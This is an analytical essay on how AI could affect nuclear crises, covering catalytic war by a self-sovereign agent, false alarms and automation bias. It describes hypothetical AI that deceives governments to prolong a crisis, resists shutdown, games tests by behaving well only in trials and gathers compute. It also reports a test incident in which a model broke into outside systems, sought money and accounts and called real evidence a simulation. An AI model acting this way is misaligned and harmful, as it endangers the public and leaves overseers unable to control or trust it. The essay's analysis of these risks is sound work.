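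Their example from 1757 comes closer to brinkmanship. The French general Montcalm was besieging the British at Fort William Henry, in what is now New York State, with the help of warriors from many Indigenous nations. He warned the defenders that he might be unable to restrain these allies once his guns opened fire. The British held out for another week, then surrendered on a promise of safe passage. The warriors' only pay was plunder, and they felt that the surrender terms had cheated them of it. They attacked the retreating column and caused dozens of casualties. Montcalm had used his lack of control over his allies as a threat, and it also kept him from stopping them when he needed to.

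Rovner doubts that this third mechanism gives a state any leverage. In the cases Pauly and McDermott collect, he sees enraged victims who retaliated and little sign that anyone gained a concession. Victims of an attack that the other government could not prevent have little reason to trust its promises. Pauly and McDermott reply that they agree in principle but think the net effect is still unclear.

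### How much control leaders have

The balance between these mechanisms varies from one crisis to another. The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald classify nuclear crises into four models, based on whether either side could gain from using nuclear weapons first and how far the leaders can control escalation.

| Model | Incentive to use nuclear weapons first | Leaders' control | Example |
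|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | High | Border standoff between India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | High | Kargil War between India and Pakistan, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | Low | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Strong | Low | A possible crisis between the United States and North Korea |

Control means that leaders decide each step, even if they decide to escalate. To judge control, Bell and Macdonald look for firm command over nuclear weapons, red lines that both sides understand, nuclear forces well away from the conventional fighting, and reliable ways to communicate. In the Kargil War, the Indian government knew that crossing the line dividing Kashmir might provoke a nuclear response, so it kept its aircraft on its own side, although Indians died as a result. In the Cuban crisis, official messages took six hours to arrive. When an American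 U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles that their pilots could have fired.

Schelling's theory therefore describes only one of the four models well. The Kargil War also suggests that a crisis can begin with a failure of control and still be controllable later. Historians disagree about how much Pakistan's prime minister knew of his army's plans beforehand. All four signs of control depend on people and machines doing what their leaders expect. An AI system that ignored orders would weaken the first sign, and one that altered messages would weaken the fourth. A crisis that appeared to fit the staircase model might then behave like the firestorm model.

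### Three cases of agents with their own aims

On 27 October 1962, Soviet air defences in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot. In *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev* (1962), the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, reported that the plane had spent an hour and 21 minutes over the island photographing Soviet troop positions. The air defence crews shot it down with two missiles to keep the pictures from the Americans.

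Moscow had no chance to stop the shot, but it regained control within a day. In *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), Malinovsky told Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, code-named "Pavlov", that he had been "too hasty" while an agreement was emerging, and ordered him to start dismantling the missiles. Two and a half hours later, Malinovsky (1962) added to an order against using anti-aircraft missiles by forbidding fighters to take off, in case they collided with American planes. A translator's note to another copy of Malinovsky's report (1962) cites Russian sources who describe his response to Pliyev as mild, which suggests that Moscow saw the shootdown as excess zeal.

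The officers had much less freedom with nuclear weapons. According to *Warsaw Pact*, an account of Soviet nuclear command, the general staff had drafted an order that would have let Pliyev use tactical nuclear missiles against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. Malinovsky declined to sign it. Cables on 22 and 25 October then prohibited any use of nuclear weapons without explicit authorisation.

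Washington could not tell that the shot was unauthorised. Kennedy's advisers discussed it as a Soviet escalation, much as Jervis's argument would predict. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that night that the military was demanding to answer fire with fire. The president chose to wait, the kind of decision Pauly and McDermott have in mind. The case also counts somewhat against Rovner's doubts, because the shootdown alarmed Khrushchev too and gave both governments a reason to settle quickly. But because the fear affected both sides, it is hard to say it gave either an advantage.

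Fidel Castro was a Soviet ally who made his own decisions. On the night of 26 October, he wrote to Khrushchev predicting an American attack within one to three days. He argued that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons and should remove that danger for good. Khrushchev read this as a proposal for a first strike and replied that Cuba would have burned in the war that followed. Castro answered that he had meant a response to an invasion, not an unprovoked strike.

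Khrushchev could refuse Castro because Soviet troops held the warheads, but he had less power over what Castro himself controlled. Castro ordered his own gunners to fire on low-flying American planes, and after the superpowers had settled, he refused to let inspectors onto the island. The Americans could see his defiance, but the letter stayed secret for decades, so they did not know how far he had urged Moscow to go.

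The Kwantung Army, a Japanese force that guarded a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, went much further. On 18 September 1931, some of its officers blew up a short stretch of track, blamed Chinese troops and used the incident to begin seizing the region. They wanted its land, coal and iron as a base for future wars, and they thought the politicians in Tokyo were too timid to seize the region themselves.

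The Japanese army ministry sent a general to restrain the plotters, but they learned that he was coming and brought their plan forward by about ten days. When he arrived, one of them took him out to dinner, and the attack began that night. The cabinet decided against widening the conflict but could not enforce its decision. The Japanese commander in Korea sent troops across the border without the emperor's sanction, and the cabinet approved the money for them afterwards. By the following spring, the army had set up a puppet state.

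Foreign governments could tell that the army and the cabinet wanted different things, but not which would prevail. The Chinese commander ordered his troops not to resist, and China appealed to the League of Nations, where Japan's delegates promised a withdrawal that the army did not carry out. The American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, held back at first because he feared pressure would weaken the moderates in Tokyo. Knowing about the split made him more patient, which gave the officers time. Japan's rivals had no nuclear weapons, so the officers were not risking their country's destruction the way a nuclear power's subordinates might.

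### How far an AI would resemble them

Of these agents, the Manchurian plotters were the most like a misaligned, purposeful AI. They had an aim their government did not share, waited for a suitable moment, and changed their timing when someone tried to stop them. A fixed hazard rate cannot describe this danger, because the attempt to reduce it made it come sooner.

An agent of this kind could also influence the human decision that Pauly and McDermott put at the centre of a crisis. Suppose that incidents carry, on average, a 10% chance of provoking a fatal response, but that one kind carries 40%. Accidents would produce that kind only occasionally, but a system whose goals favoured escalation could choose it every time. This would raise the weekly risk in the earlier example from 1% to 4% without any more incidents. The system could also provoke a leader repeatedly. A leader with a 10% chance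 of overreacting to each incident has a 41% chance of overreacting at least once in five. A system whose goals required peace could steer both sides away from the most provocative incidents.

The likeness between these people and an AI system is limited, because the people usually had a stake in their own side's survival. The Soviet gunners in Cuba would have been among the first to die in an American attack, and the officers in Manchuria wanted a stronger Japan. Castro is a partial exception, since he seemed ready to accept Cuba's destruction. An AI system might have no such stake, or it might want to avoid war for other reasons, such as needing power stations that a war would destroy.

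Governments could also dismiss human agents or persuade them. Malinovsky could control his officers by telegram alone because they accepted his right to give orders. Khrushchev's envoy Anastas Mikoyan spent most of November 1962 in Havana reconciling Castro to the settlement. The government in Tokyo had the formal power to dismiss its officers but lacked the will to use it. An AI system might obey an order to shut down. But if it was protecting its aims against correction, it might take the order as a reason to hurry, as the plotters did with the general's visit.

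In the debate among Hymans and colleagues, Marika Landau-Wells argues that a brinkmanship threat works through the target's beliefs. The target needs no special knowledge of the other leader, because an ordinary understanding of people is enough to imagine why someone might launch. Kennedy's advisers could not tell who had ordered the shot at the U-2, but they could easily imagine why an air-defence crew would fire at a spy plane. They would have had no such intuition about an AI system's motives. If they already tended to see a rival government as united, they would probably have taken the system's act for that government's decision.

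## The view that an AI with its own aims is a third party to the crisis

The Soviet gunners, Castro and the Manchurian plotters each belonged to one side of a dispute. Cold War strategists also worried about outsiders who, for their own ends, might push two nuclear powers into war. If an AI system with its own aims resembles one of these outsiders, brinkmanship becomes a game with three players, and the two governments can no longer attribute the danger only to their own moves and bad luck.

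### Catalytic war

A catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party deliberately starts or widens. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction without being changed by it. During the Cold War, the main fear about catalytic war was that a small or new nuclear power would set off a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. The idea reached academic journals with Donald Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962).

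No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened, and many writers thought the idea unworkable, as Johnson notes in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021). A small state that fired on a superpower would have to hide where the missile came from and would risk destruction if it failed.

Schelling discussed a related case, Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, in his magazine article on accidental war. In the novel, Cairo responds to British and American gestures by bombing Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia because somebody has to decide within minutes. Cairo is not trying to start that larger war. Schelling suspects the plot is too easy, because two of the large countries in it are planning a war anyway. His objection applies to catalytic war generally, since an outsider needs to do much less to start a war between two powers that are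 already close to fighting.

An outsider may also want a crisis without a war. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls a nuclear posture "catalytic" if it is designed to make a powerful patron intervene. According to a review of his book on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2015), South Africa, Israel and Pakistan all began with this posture. A state that adopts it wants to alarm its patron into stepping in, and a nuclear war would defeat that purpose. This is the more useful precedent for AI because it shows how a third party could deliberately raise the danger of nuclear war while hoping to avoid one.

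### From human third parties to AI agents

Johnson revived the idea because he thought new technology had made it easier to carry out. A group that could never build or steal a nuclear weapon might still fabricate evidence, or disguise a cyberattack so that each of two rivals blamed the other. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, his summary of the article for the Modern War Institute, opens with a false news report from 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too, and Israel's defence ministry then exposed the story as fiction. The episode shows that a fake report can prompt a nuclear warning from a minister, though one official denial may be enough to stop the deception. Johnson accepts that detection tools or private assurances between governments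 might also defeat it.

In Johnson's account, people use AI as a tool for their own aims. A review of his book for the Arms Control Association likewise describes the third parties as nonstate actors or states without nuclear weapons. This helps explain why Johnson can class catalytic escalation as unintentional. Neither government meant to fight, so for them the war is an accident, even though a third party planned it.

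In a short newsletter post from September, *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda (2026) describes two nuclear-armed rivals, A and B, and a third party, C, that gains something from a war or crisis between them. Earlier writers took C to be a smaller nuclear state, an ally or a terrorist group. Panda argues that C could be an AI agent with its own aims, or several acting together, with no person directing it. He had not seen the idea anywhere else, so there is little criticism of it yet.

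He has in mind the kind of agent described in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an AI system that can pay for and extend its own operation without human involvement. It works without supervision, earns and spends its own money, moves or copies itself between computers, and changes its methods when conditions change. To keep going, its expected earnings must at least cover its running costs, and it must start new copies faster than hosting companies or others remove them.

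Partial versions of self-sovereign agents already exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that keep their cryptographic keys inside sealed hardware, so that even the person who launched them cannot take the keys or sign in their place. On Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024, agents hold their own digital wallets, issue tokens to pay their costs and create successors. Qu and colleagues consider such systems fragile because most depend on a single source of income, usually joke cryptocurrencies. As of April 2026, they knew of no fully self-sovereign agent. They cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard, but agents have improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to how far off a self-sustaining agent is.

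Panda's clearest explanation of why such an agent would want a crisis concerns compute, the processing power an AI needs to run. If A and B are competing to regulate advanced AI, and their rules begin to threaten the computers that C relies on, C might find a crisis between them useful, presumably because governments absorbed in a confrontation have less attention for data centres. Panda suggests that C could plant false evidence or messages, break into computer systems, or pay people to cause trouble. He adds that false messages could calm a crisis as well as inflame it.

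A chemical catalyst is not consumed by the reaction it speeds up, but an AI that runs on computers in A and B, or on electricity from their power stations, might not survive a nuclear war between them. It could have reasons both to prolong the crisis and to stop it from becoming a nuclear war.

### The third player in the model

Panda makes his case in words, but it can be written in the notation of the earlier models. In those models, the risk of war in a given week is h(s1, s2), where s1 and s2 are the two states' moves. With a purposeful AI, it becomes h(s1, s2, a), where a is the AI's move. The AI observes both states and replies with the action that has the highest expected value, given how it values peace, continued crisis and war.

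Suppose the two governments either press their demands or ease off, while the AI can do nothing, stir up trouble or calm things down. The table gives invented probabilities for the coming week. Its last column applies to an AI that values another week of crisis at 10, a settlement at 0 and war at -100, and looks only one week ahead.

| What the states do | What the AI does | Settlement | Crisis continues | War | Value to the AI |
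|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both press | Nothing | 5% | 91% | 4% | 5.1 |
| Both press | Stirs up trouble | 3% | 91% | 6% | 3.1 |
| Both press | Calms things down | 7% | 91% | 2% | 7.1 |
| Both ease off | Nothing | 40% | 59% | 1% | 4.9 |
| Both ease off | Stirs up trouble | 10% | 87% | 3% | 5.7 |
| Both ease off | Calms things down | 49.5% | 50% | 0.5% | 4.5 |

When both states press, the AI does best by calming them, because the crisis will probably continue anyway and the main risk to the AI is war between them. When they ease off, a settlement becomes likely, and the AI does best by stirring up trouble. Easing off would have cut the weekly risk of war from 4% to 1% without the AI, but with the AI it raises the risk from 2% to 3%.

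The AI also delays the settlement, so the states face the higher risk for longer. If both states keep to the same course until the crisis ends, the chance that it ends in war is the weekly chance of war divided by the combined weekly chance of war or settlement. For states that ease off, the chance of war is 1/41, or 2.4%, without the AI and 3/13, or 23%, with it.

Other preferences give different results. The next table adds an AI that values a settlement at 10, a week of crisis at 0 and war at -100, and another that values war at 100 and everything else at 0.

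| What the AI prefers | Weekly risk of war if both press | Weekly risk if both ease off | Chance the crisis ends in war if both press | Chance if both ease off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI present | 4% | 1% | 44% | 2.4% |
| A settlement | 2% | 0.5% | 22% | 1% |
| Continued crisis without war | 2% | 3% | 22% | 23% |
| War | 6% | 3% | 67% | 23% |

An AI that prefers a settlement makes both states safer, but it weakens any threat they base on the risk of war. An AI that prefers war is the most dangerous of the three types when the states press, but they can still cut the danger by about two thirds by easing off. If the AI prefers a continued crisis, the states' conduct makes almost no difference to whether they go to war.

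Someone who regards AI as one more source of chance could correctly object that, once the AI's preferences are settled, its best reply depends only on the two states' moves, s1 and s2, so the risk is still a function of those moves. But the governments would have to know the AI's preferences to work out the function, and records of accidents in earlier crises would not reveal them. The governments could also change the AI's reply by changing what it stood to gain, which they could not do with a random accident. If they credibly promised to leave its computers alone, and a settlement became worth 5 to it instead of 0, it would switch from stirring up trouble to calming things down. The weekly risk for states that eased off would then fall from 3% to 0.5%.

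The governments would seldom be sure that such an AI was involved. If they thought there was a 10% chance that an AI preferring continued crisis was involved, and a 90% chance that no AI was, easing off would carry a 4.5% chance of eventual war and pressing would carry a 42% chance. Easing off would still be much better, although it would carry nearly double the risk of war that it would without the AI.

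The third player in the formula could also be a terrorist group or a small state, since both have preferences and respond to what the two powers do. But others can threaten a state's territory and people, or a terrorist group's members. A self-sovereign agent could be harder to threaten, because it would have copies and its enemies might not know where they were.

### Whether the AI would have to want war

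Panda accepts that a reasonably aligned AI's goals should not include nuclear war, but he argues that a more limited goal, such as securing compute or competing with other agents, could still make a crisis useful to the AI. Qu and colleagues assume goals of this kind, such as survival or steady revenue, which the developer sets and the agent does not rewrite. An agent pursuing one of them might be doing just what its developer asked, though neither government in the crisis had any say in that goal.

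In the example, the AI that prefers continued crisis considers war by far the worst outcome. It still stirs up trouble because doing so raises the chance of another week of crisis by 28 percentage points and the chance of war by only two. This benefits the AI as long as its loss from war is less than 140, the value it places on fourteen weeks of crisis.

The reply to the objection therefore works only within limits. An AI that minded nuclear war as much as most people do would put the harm of war far above 140 and leave the talks alone. But it might still misjudge the danger, as leaders in past crises have done. If it believed that stirring up trouble raised the chance of war by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would go ahead unless it put the harm above 2,800. So even an AI with a limited aim is dangerous if it cares too little about war or is too confident that it can prevent one.

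A well-aligned system would presumably also refuse to deceive governments, even when it would gain by it. Qu and colleagues expect strong legal and ethical constraints to rule out many profitable but harmful strategies, but they don't expect the constraints to hold in every case, because an agent that has to earn its living for a long time may drift towards whatever is profitable. Panda's argument depends on an agent whose alignment has failed in some way like this, which is less extreme than assuming an agent that wants a war.

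### What happens to the properties of the risk

An AI that exploits a crisis gives the risk a purpose, which Schelling did not allow for in his account of the threat. The risk may also no longer depend on what the states do, as in the example of the AI that prefers continued crisis.

If the AI turns on its principal, some of the danger falls on one state alone, so each state needs its own value of h. In the earlier example, states with resolves of 5% and 10% could hold out for five and ten weeks at a shared weekly risk of 1%. If the second state's AI adds a separate 1.5% weekly chance of an equally bad disaster for that state only, its weekly risk rises to about 2.5%, and it reaches its limit after four weeks. The less resolute state would then outlast it, provided that both knew the risks and that giving way would end them.

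An AI that refuses to stop keeps h above zero after a state has withdrawn. Faulty machines can do this too, but unlike them, a purposeful AI might respond to each attempt to shut it down. This would make the remaining danger harder to estimate and to remove.

### Outside both states or inside one

Panda distinguishes the risk he describes from a loss of control inside nuclear operations, such as a badly built automatic retaliation system that starts a war. A self-sovereign agent might never touch a nuclear system. A week later, Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, made a similar argument in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026). He warned that the gravest risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe, speeds up their decisions and acts in the world "on our behalf". Panda's agent differs in that it acts on nobody's behalf.

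An AI agent outside both states endangers them but gives neither a threat to use in brinkmanship. Neither government can offer to end the danger if the other gives way, because neither can stop it. If both knew about the agent, they would have a reason to settle sooner, but neither would have a new reason to be the one that concedes. If the AI is instead part of one state's forces, that state can warn its rival that it may be unable to restrain the system, as Montcalm warned the British about his allies. The rival can then try to judge whether the warning is true and whether conceding would help.

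Panda (2026) comes closer to the inside case in a November memorandum, *‘Self-Healing’ Nuclear Command and Control Systems and AI Agents*. He imagines a communications network that repairs itself during a nuclear crisis, with an overseer agent directing thousands of others as they assess damage and find new routes for messages. No state has such a network, and Panda thinks building one would be a bad idea, but he sees why it might tempt a government. Leaders who trusted the network to keep them in touch with their forces would feel less pressure to launch on the first warning of an attack, or to hand launch authority to subordinates in advance.

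He objects that the agents would form a layer that adversaries could attack and operators could not verify. He also points out that nuclear deterrence depends partly on the fear of losing control after the first weapon detonates. Leaders who expected the network to survive might see a limited nuclear strike as less risky. In Schelling's terms, the network might lower the risk of accident at each step while making leaders more willing to take the next step.

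These dangers can arise even if every agent in the network faithfully pursues the goal its operators gave it. The network in Panda's November memorandum is part of someone's forces and exists to serve its operators. The agent in his September post has its own aims and is outside anyone's forces. The hardest case for brinkmanship is an AI that has its own aims and is also part of someone's forces, and an argument about it has to draw on both sources.

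An inside system with its own aims would have advantages over an outsider, because the government would pay for its electricity and hardware, and officers would be inclined to trust the messages it passed on. Qu and colleagues note that an agent that depends on a sponsor is easy to stop, because the sponsor can shut down the program or cancel its access. But engineers would design a self-healing network to survive the loss of any one part, and a network that an enemy could not easily disable might also be hard for its owner to switch off. Panda suggests that such a network could help leaders negotiate an end to a nuclear war already under way. If the agents running it fared better during the crisis, they could prolong it without attacking anyone, simply by delaying an offer to stand down until it was too late.

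## The view that error and haste remain the main danger

An AI agent could prolong a crisis on purpose only if it had aims of its own and enough skill to deceive two governments, but a false alarm requires neither. Many people who study nuclear risk therefore think the debate about what goals AI systems might have distracts from the more ordinary danger that officials will act too fast on a machine's error. Slovic and Lin (2026) make this case in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, arguing that today's systems could cause a nuclear war while people remain nominally in charge, even if no machine launches a weapon, recommends a strike or intends harm.

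### Human judgment under pressure

Slovic and Lin propose that AI can amplify the blind spots in human judgment, speed up the spiral in which each side reacts to the other, and give leaders more information than they can absorb.

They have the most evidence for the blind spots, especially "psychic numbing", the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran, which a nuclear strike on a major city could end sooner and without further American troop deaths. Some respondents read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, others 2 million. Support was 31.6% in the first group and 27.6% in the second, so a twentyfold rise in deaths reduced support by only four percentage points.

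The researchers later showed respondents both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%, because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison. The respondents had explicit casualty figures throughout, so Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate information from AI would not by itself prevent such choices. An AI planning tool might also push a leader towards nuclear use just by listing an extra option, without making any error.

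The survey did not involve AI. The victims in the scenario were Iranians, so it doesn't show whether people are as numb to deaths on their own side. If leaders were that numb, they would run larger risks in a crisis, much as they would if missile defence had reduced the expected damage.

Slovic and Lin rely more on scenarios when they discuss speed and information overload. In one, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads this as possible preparation for something worse. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, explains how sensible caution could make such a moment more dangerous. When a government takes precautions on an uncertain warning, its rival reacts to them, and the government may then take that reaction as confirmation of the warning.

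### Lines that only one side can see

Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, places this kind of misreading within an older theory of inadvertent escalation, which happens when a state crosses a line it considers harmless but its rival considers important. The political scientist Barry Posen traced the problem to three causes: states mistake each other's defensive measures for threats, they fight with poor information, and their militaries favour offensive plans. Johnson argues that AI could aggravate all three.

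One of his examples is a war between the United States and China. China mixes its conventional and nuclear missiles, and AI makes mobile launchers easier to find and hit. American commanders might think they were attacking conventional forces, while Chinese leaders thought the United States was starting to disarm them and felt pressure to use their nuclear weapons before losing them. Every step would be a deliberate order, unlike an accident such as a climber slipping, but the side giving the order would not intend the meaning the other side took from it.

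Johnson illustrates his argument with two events, neither of which he attributes to AI. In 2018, a mistaken phone alert warned people in Hawaii of an incoming missile. In 2019, false and doctored images spread on Indian social media after a terrorist attack in Kashmir and added to calls for retaliation against Pakistan. He also finds that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, which suggests that a capability can cause alarm before it exists. But he accepts that AI could make warning systems more reliable, for instance by helping China tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one.

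### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Michael Horowitz, one of the two researchers behind the Estonian experiment, is more interested in whether people's trust in a machine matches its performance. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he expects the danger to be greatest early on, when enthusiasm exceeds what the technology can do. Users are then prone to automation bias, leaving the machine to make judgments they are better placed to make themselves. Later, perhaps after some accidents, they may trust it too little and ignore a correct message that an alarm is false. With experience, their trust should come to match the machine's record.

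Horowitz describes several ways overconfidence could make war more likely. A government might hand early warning to software trained on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones to learn from, and then remove the officers who would have questioned it. It might put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or bombers. AI outside nuclear forces could also raise the risk, because governments that feared a very fast conventional defeat might plan to launch on warning or give commanders launch authority in advance. He expects states that doubt their second-strike forces, such as North Korea or Pakistan, to be more tempted to take these risks than states that feel secure.

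Horowitz also sees reasons for calm. Militaries want their weapons to work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control, and faster detection could give a leader more time to think. He says there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability, so he relies on evidence from other fields. In a laboratory study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people who had no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed its advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

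More recent evidence from soldiers suggests the opposite. *Black Box Warfare*, a study whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. They tended to distrust its advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. If officers were as wary of a machine that reported a nuclear attack, automation bias would be a smaller problem than Horowitz fears. But the soldiers knew the advice came from an AI, and people who receive an intelligence report may not know that an AI helped write it.

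### From a chatbot to aircraft in the air

AI is spreading faster through intelligence work than through nuclear command. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Scharre and Depp argued that AI in nuclear operations could have "world-ending effects" if governments used it badly, but could reduce the risk if it improved early warning and made second-strike forces more resilient. Their follow-up, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), finds that the Pentagon has given nuclear uses lower priority, apart from work such as cybersecurity for command networks. The department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran.

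A mistake during that war shows how an error can spread. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Schuler (2026) describes the sequence of events in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, using intelligence related to its manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo was connected to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military and looked like any other.

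The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

The story comes from four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source said the episode "almost started a war". That is possible, but China would have had to respond to the boarding with force, and it would have taken several more decisions for that fight to become a nuclear exchange.

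Nothing in the story suggests that the chatbot had an aim of its own. It made an error, and the analyst's second use of AI made the error harder to notice. The military then launched aircraft before anyone had checked the evidence, the kind of early, visible response RSIS warns about.

The Irregular Warfare Center recounts the best-known false alarm of the Cold War, in 1983, when Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for a missile. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was working directly with the warning system. He doubted it and reported a malfunction. The officers who received the report on the Chinese ship, by contrast, had only a finished document to question.

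### A warning chain in numbers

A nuclear warning chain could fail in the same way. Suppose a false alarm has to pass a watch officer and then a second team before it reaches the leader, who may respond in a way that leads to war. Without AI, the second team works from separate data. With AI, false alarms are half as common, but the second team reads the AI's report instead of the data. The figures in the table are invented.

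| Step | No AI | AI that the officer trusts | AI that the officer distrusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm occurs this week | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| The watch officer accepts it | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| The second team confirms it | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| The leader's response leads to war | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Weekly risk of war | 0.125% | 0.54% | 0.135% |

The AI makes half as many mistakes as the old system, yet when the officer trusts it, the risk of war is more than four times as high. To return the risk to its original level, the AI would have to cut false alarms from 20% a week to about 2.3%. If the officer distrusts it, as the Israeli soldiers might, the risk is still slightly higher than before, because the second check now mostly repeats the first.

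This danger fits Schelling's argument fairly well. The warning chain has no goal that war would serve, and false alarms should become rarer and easier to dismiss when both sides stand their forces down. But a risk puts pressure on an opponent only if the opponent can see it. If Beijing did not know about the plan to board its ship, the risk Washington ran gained it no leverage.

### What this view concedes

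Someone who thinks error is the main danger can accept that AI systems misbehave. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, describes recent tests in which systems from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' networks, and likens the systems to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it. He complains that public alarm about rogue AI left little attention for the Chinese ship, where people supervised the system throughout. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further and predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon.

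People who hold this view deny that an AI's aims deserve the most attention, mainly on the grounds that error has been more frequent. Militaries made grave errors long before modern AI. Georgia Tech (2026) lists the Iranian airliner that an American cruiser shot down in 1988 and the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that American bombers hit by mistake in 1999. No known nuclear crisis has involved an AI with its own aims. But for most of the nuclear age no AI was capable of having such a role, so the lack of past cases is weak evidence about the future.

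Simulations have not settled the matter either. In war games that Kenneth Payne ran between AI models, all-out nuclear war resulted from accidents twice as often as from a model's decision. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents in these games could only escalate a conflict. The result therefore depends a good deal on the games' rules.

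Errors could be much more common than deliberate manipulation by an AI without making up most of the danger. Suppose there were twenty dangerous errors for every manipulation, but each manipulation was fifty times as likely to end in war because the AI chose when to act. Manipulation would then account for 71% of the risk. Nobody knows the real ratios. Horowitz's analysis does not help here, because he limits it to algorithms built for specific tasks and excludes more general systems that could devise their own solutions to new problems.

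### Why the two dangers need different remedies

The usual protection against error is to add independent checks. If each check misses 10% of false warnings, independently of the others, three checks together miss one in 1,000 and four miss one in 10,000. In the warning chain above, giving the second team its own data again would cut the weekly risk from 0.54% to 0.15%, even if the watch officer still trusted the AI too much.

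A misaligned system that could learn how the checks worked would look for the one false warning in 10,000 that all four miss, rather than send false warnings at random. The fourth check would still make that warning harder to find, but it would no longer cut the risk tenfold. A second copy of the same AI would be a poor check against either accidental or deliberate false warnings, since it might make the same mistake or share the first copy's aim.

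Testing has a similar limit. A system that fails once in every 1,000 cases has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, so a clean run is good evidence that the system fails less often than that. This inference assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful even for ordinary software because peacetime data differ from crisis data, as *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Chatham House, 2025) notes. Engineers can narrow that gap with more realistic trials. But if a system could recognise a trial and behave well only then, 3,000 clean results would show little about how it would behave in real use.

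Better protections against such a system would be to limit what it can reach, keep it away from the channels people use to check its reports, and make sure they can switch it off. These measures can conflict with protection against breakdown, as the self-healing network showed.

Horowitz's main remedy is to train operators so that their trust in a system matches its record. This is sound for a system that errs only by accident, because its past accuracy is a reasonable guide to its next report. But a purposeful system could report accurately for years and then send one false warning in a crisis, and an officer whose trust matched its record would believe it.

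## Do AI systems act on aims their operators did not give them?

The four views of AI in brinkmanship differ first on the factual question of whether AI systems pursue aims that nobody gave them. Panda's argument depends on an agent with a goal that neither government chose, while Slovic and Lin think a machine's errors are dangerous enough without such a goal. By the end of 2026, there was a sizeable record of AI misconduct to check these views against, though most of it came from tests.

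AI systems can misbehave for different reasons. Suppose a navy assigns an AI system to track enemy submarines. If the system breaks into a rival's network to get better data, which no admiral would have allowed, it disregards everything except its job. If it keeps tracking after an admiral orders it to stop, it is resisting shutdown, perhaps only because the job is unfinished. If it gathers computing power on this job and on every later one, whether or not the power helps with the work, it has a stable aim of its own.

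The rival would see the same intrusion in each case. But while the navy could deal with carelessness by setting clearer limits, those limits would do little against an aim the system already had.

### Careless pursuit of an assigned task

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was asked to retrieve a piece of secret data from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents comprised seven runs of between 10 and 34 hours each. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

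The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Along the way, it looked for money and accounts it could use. Nobody had given it those goals, but each was a step towards the secret data.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the cases it covered as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. The September assessment found this belief too convenient to take at face value. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled incoming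 evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

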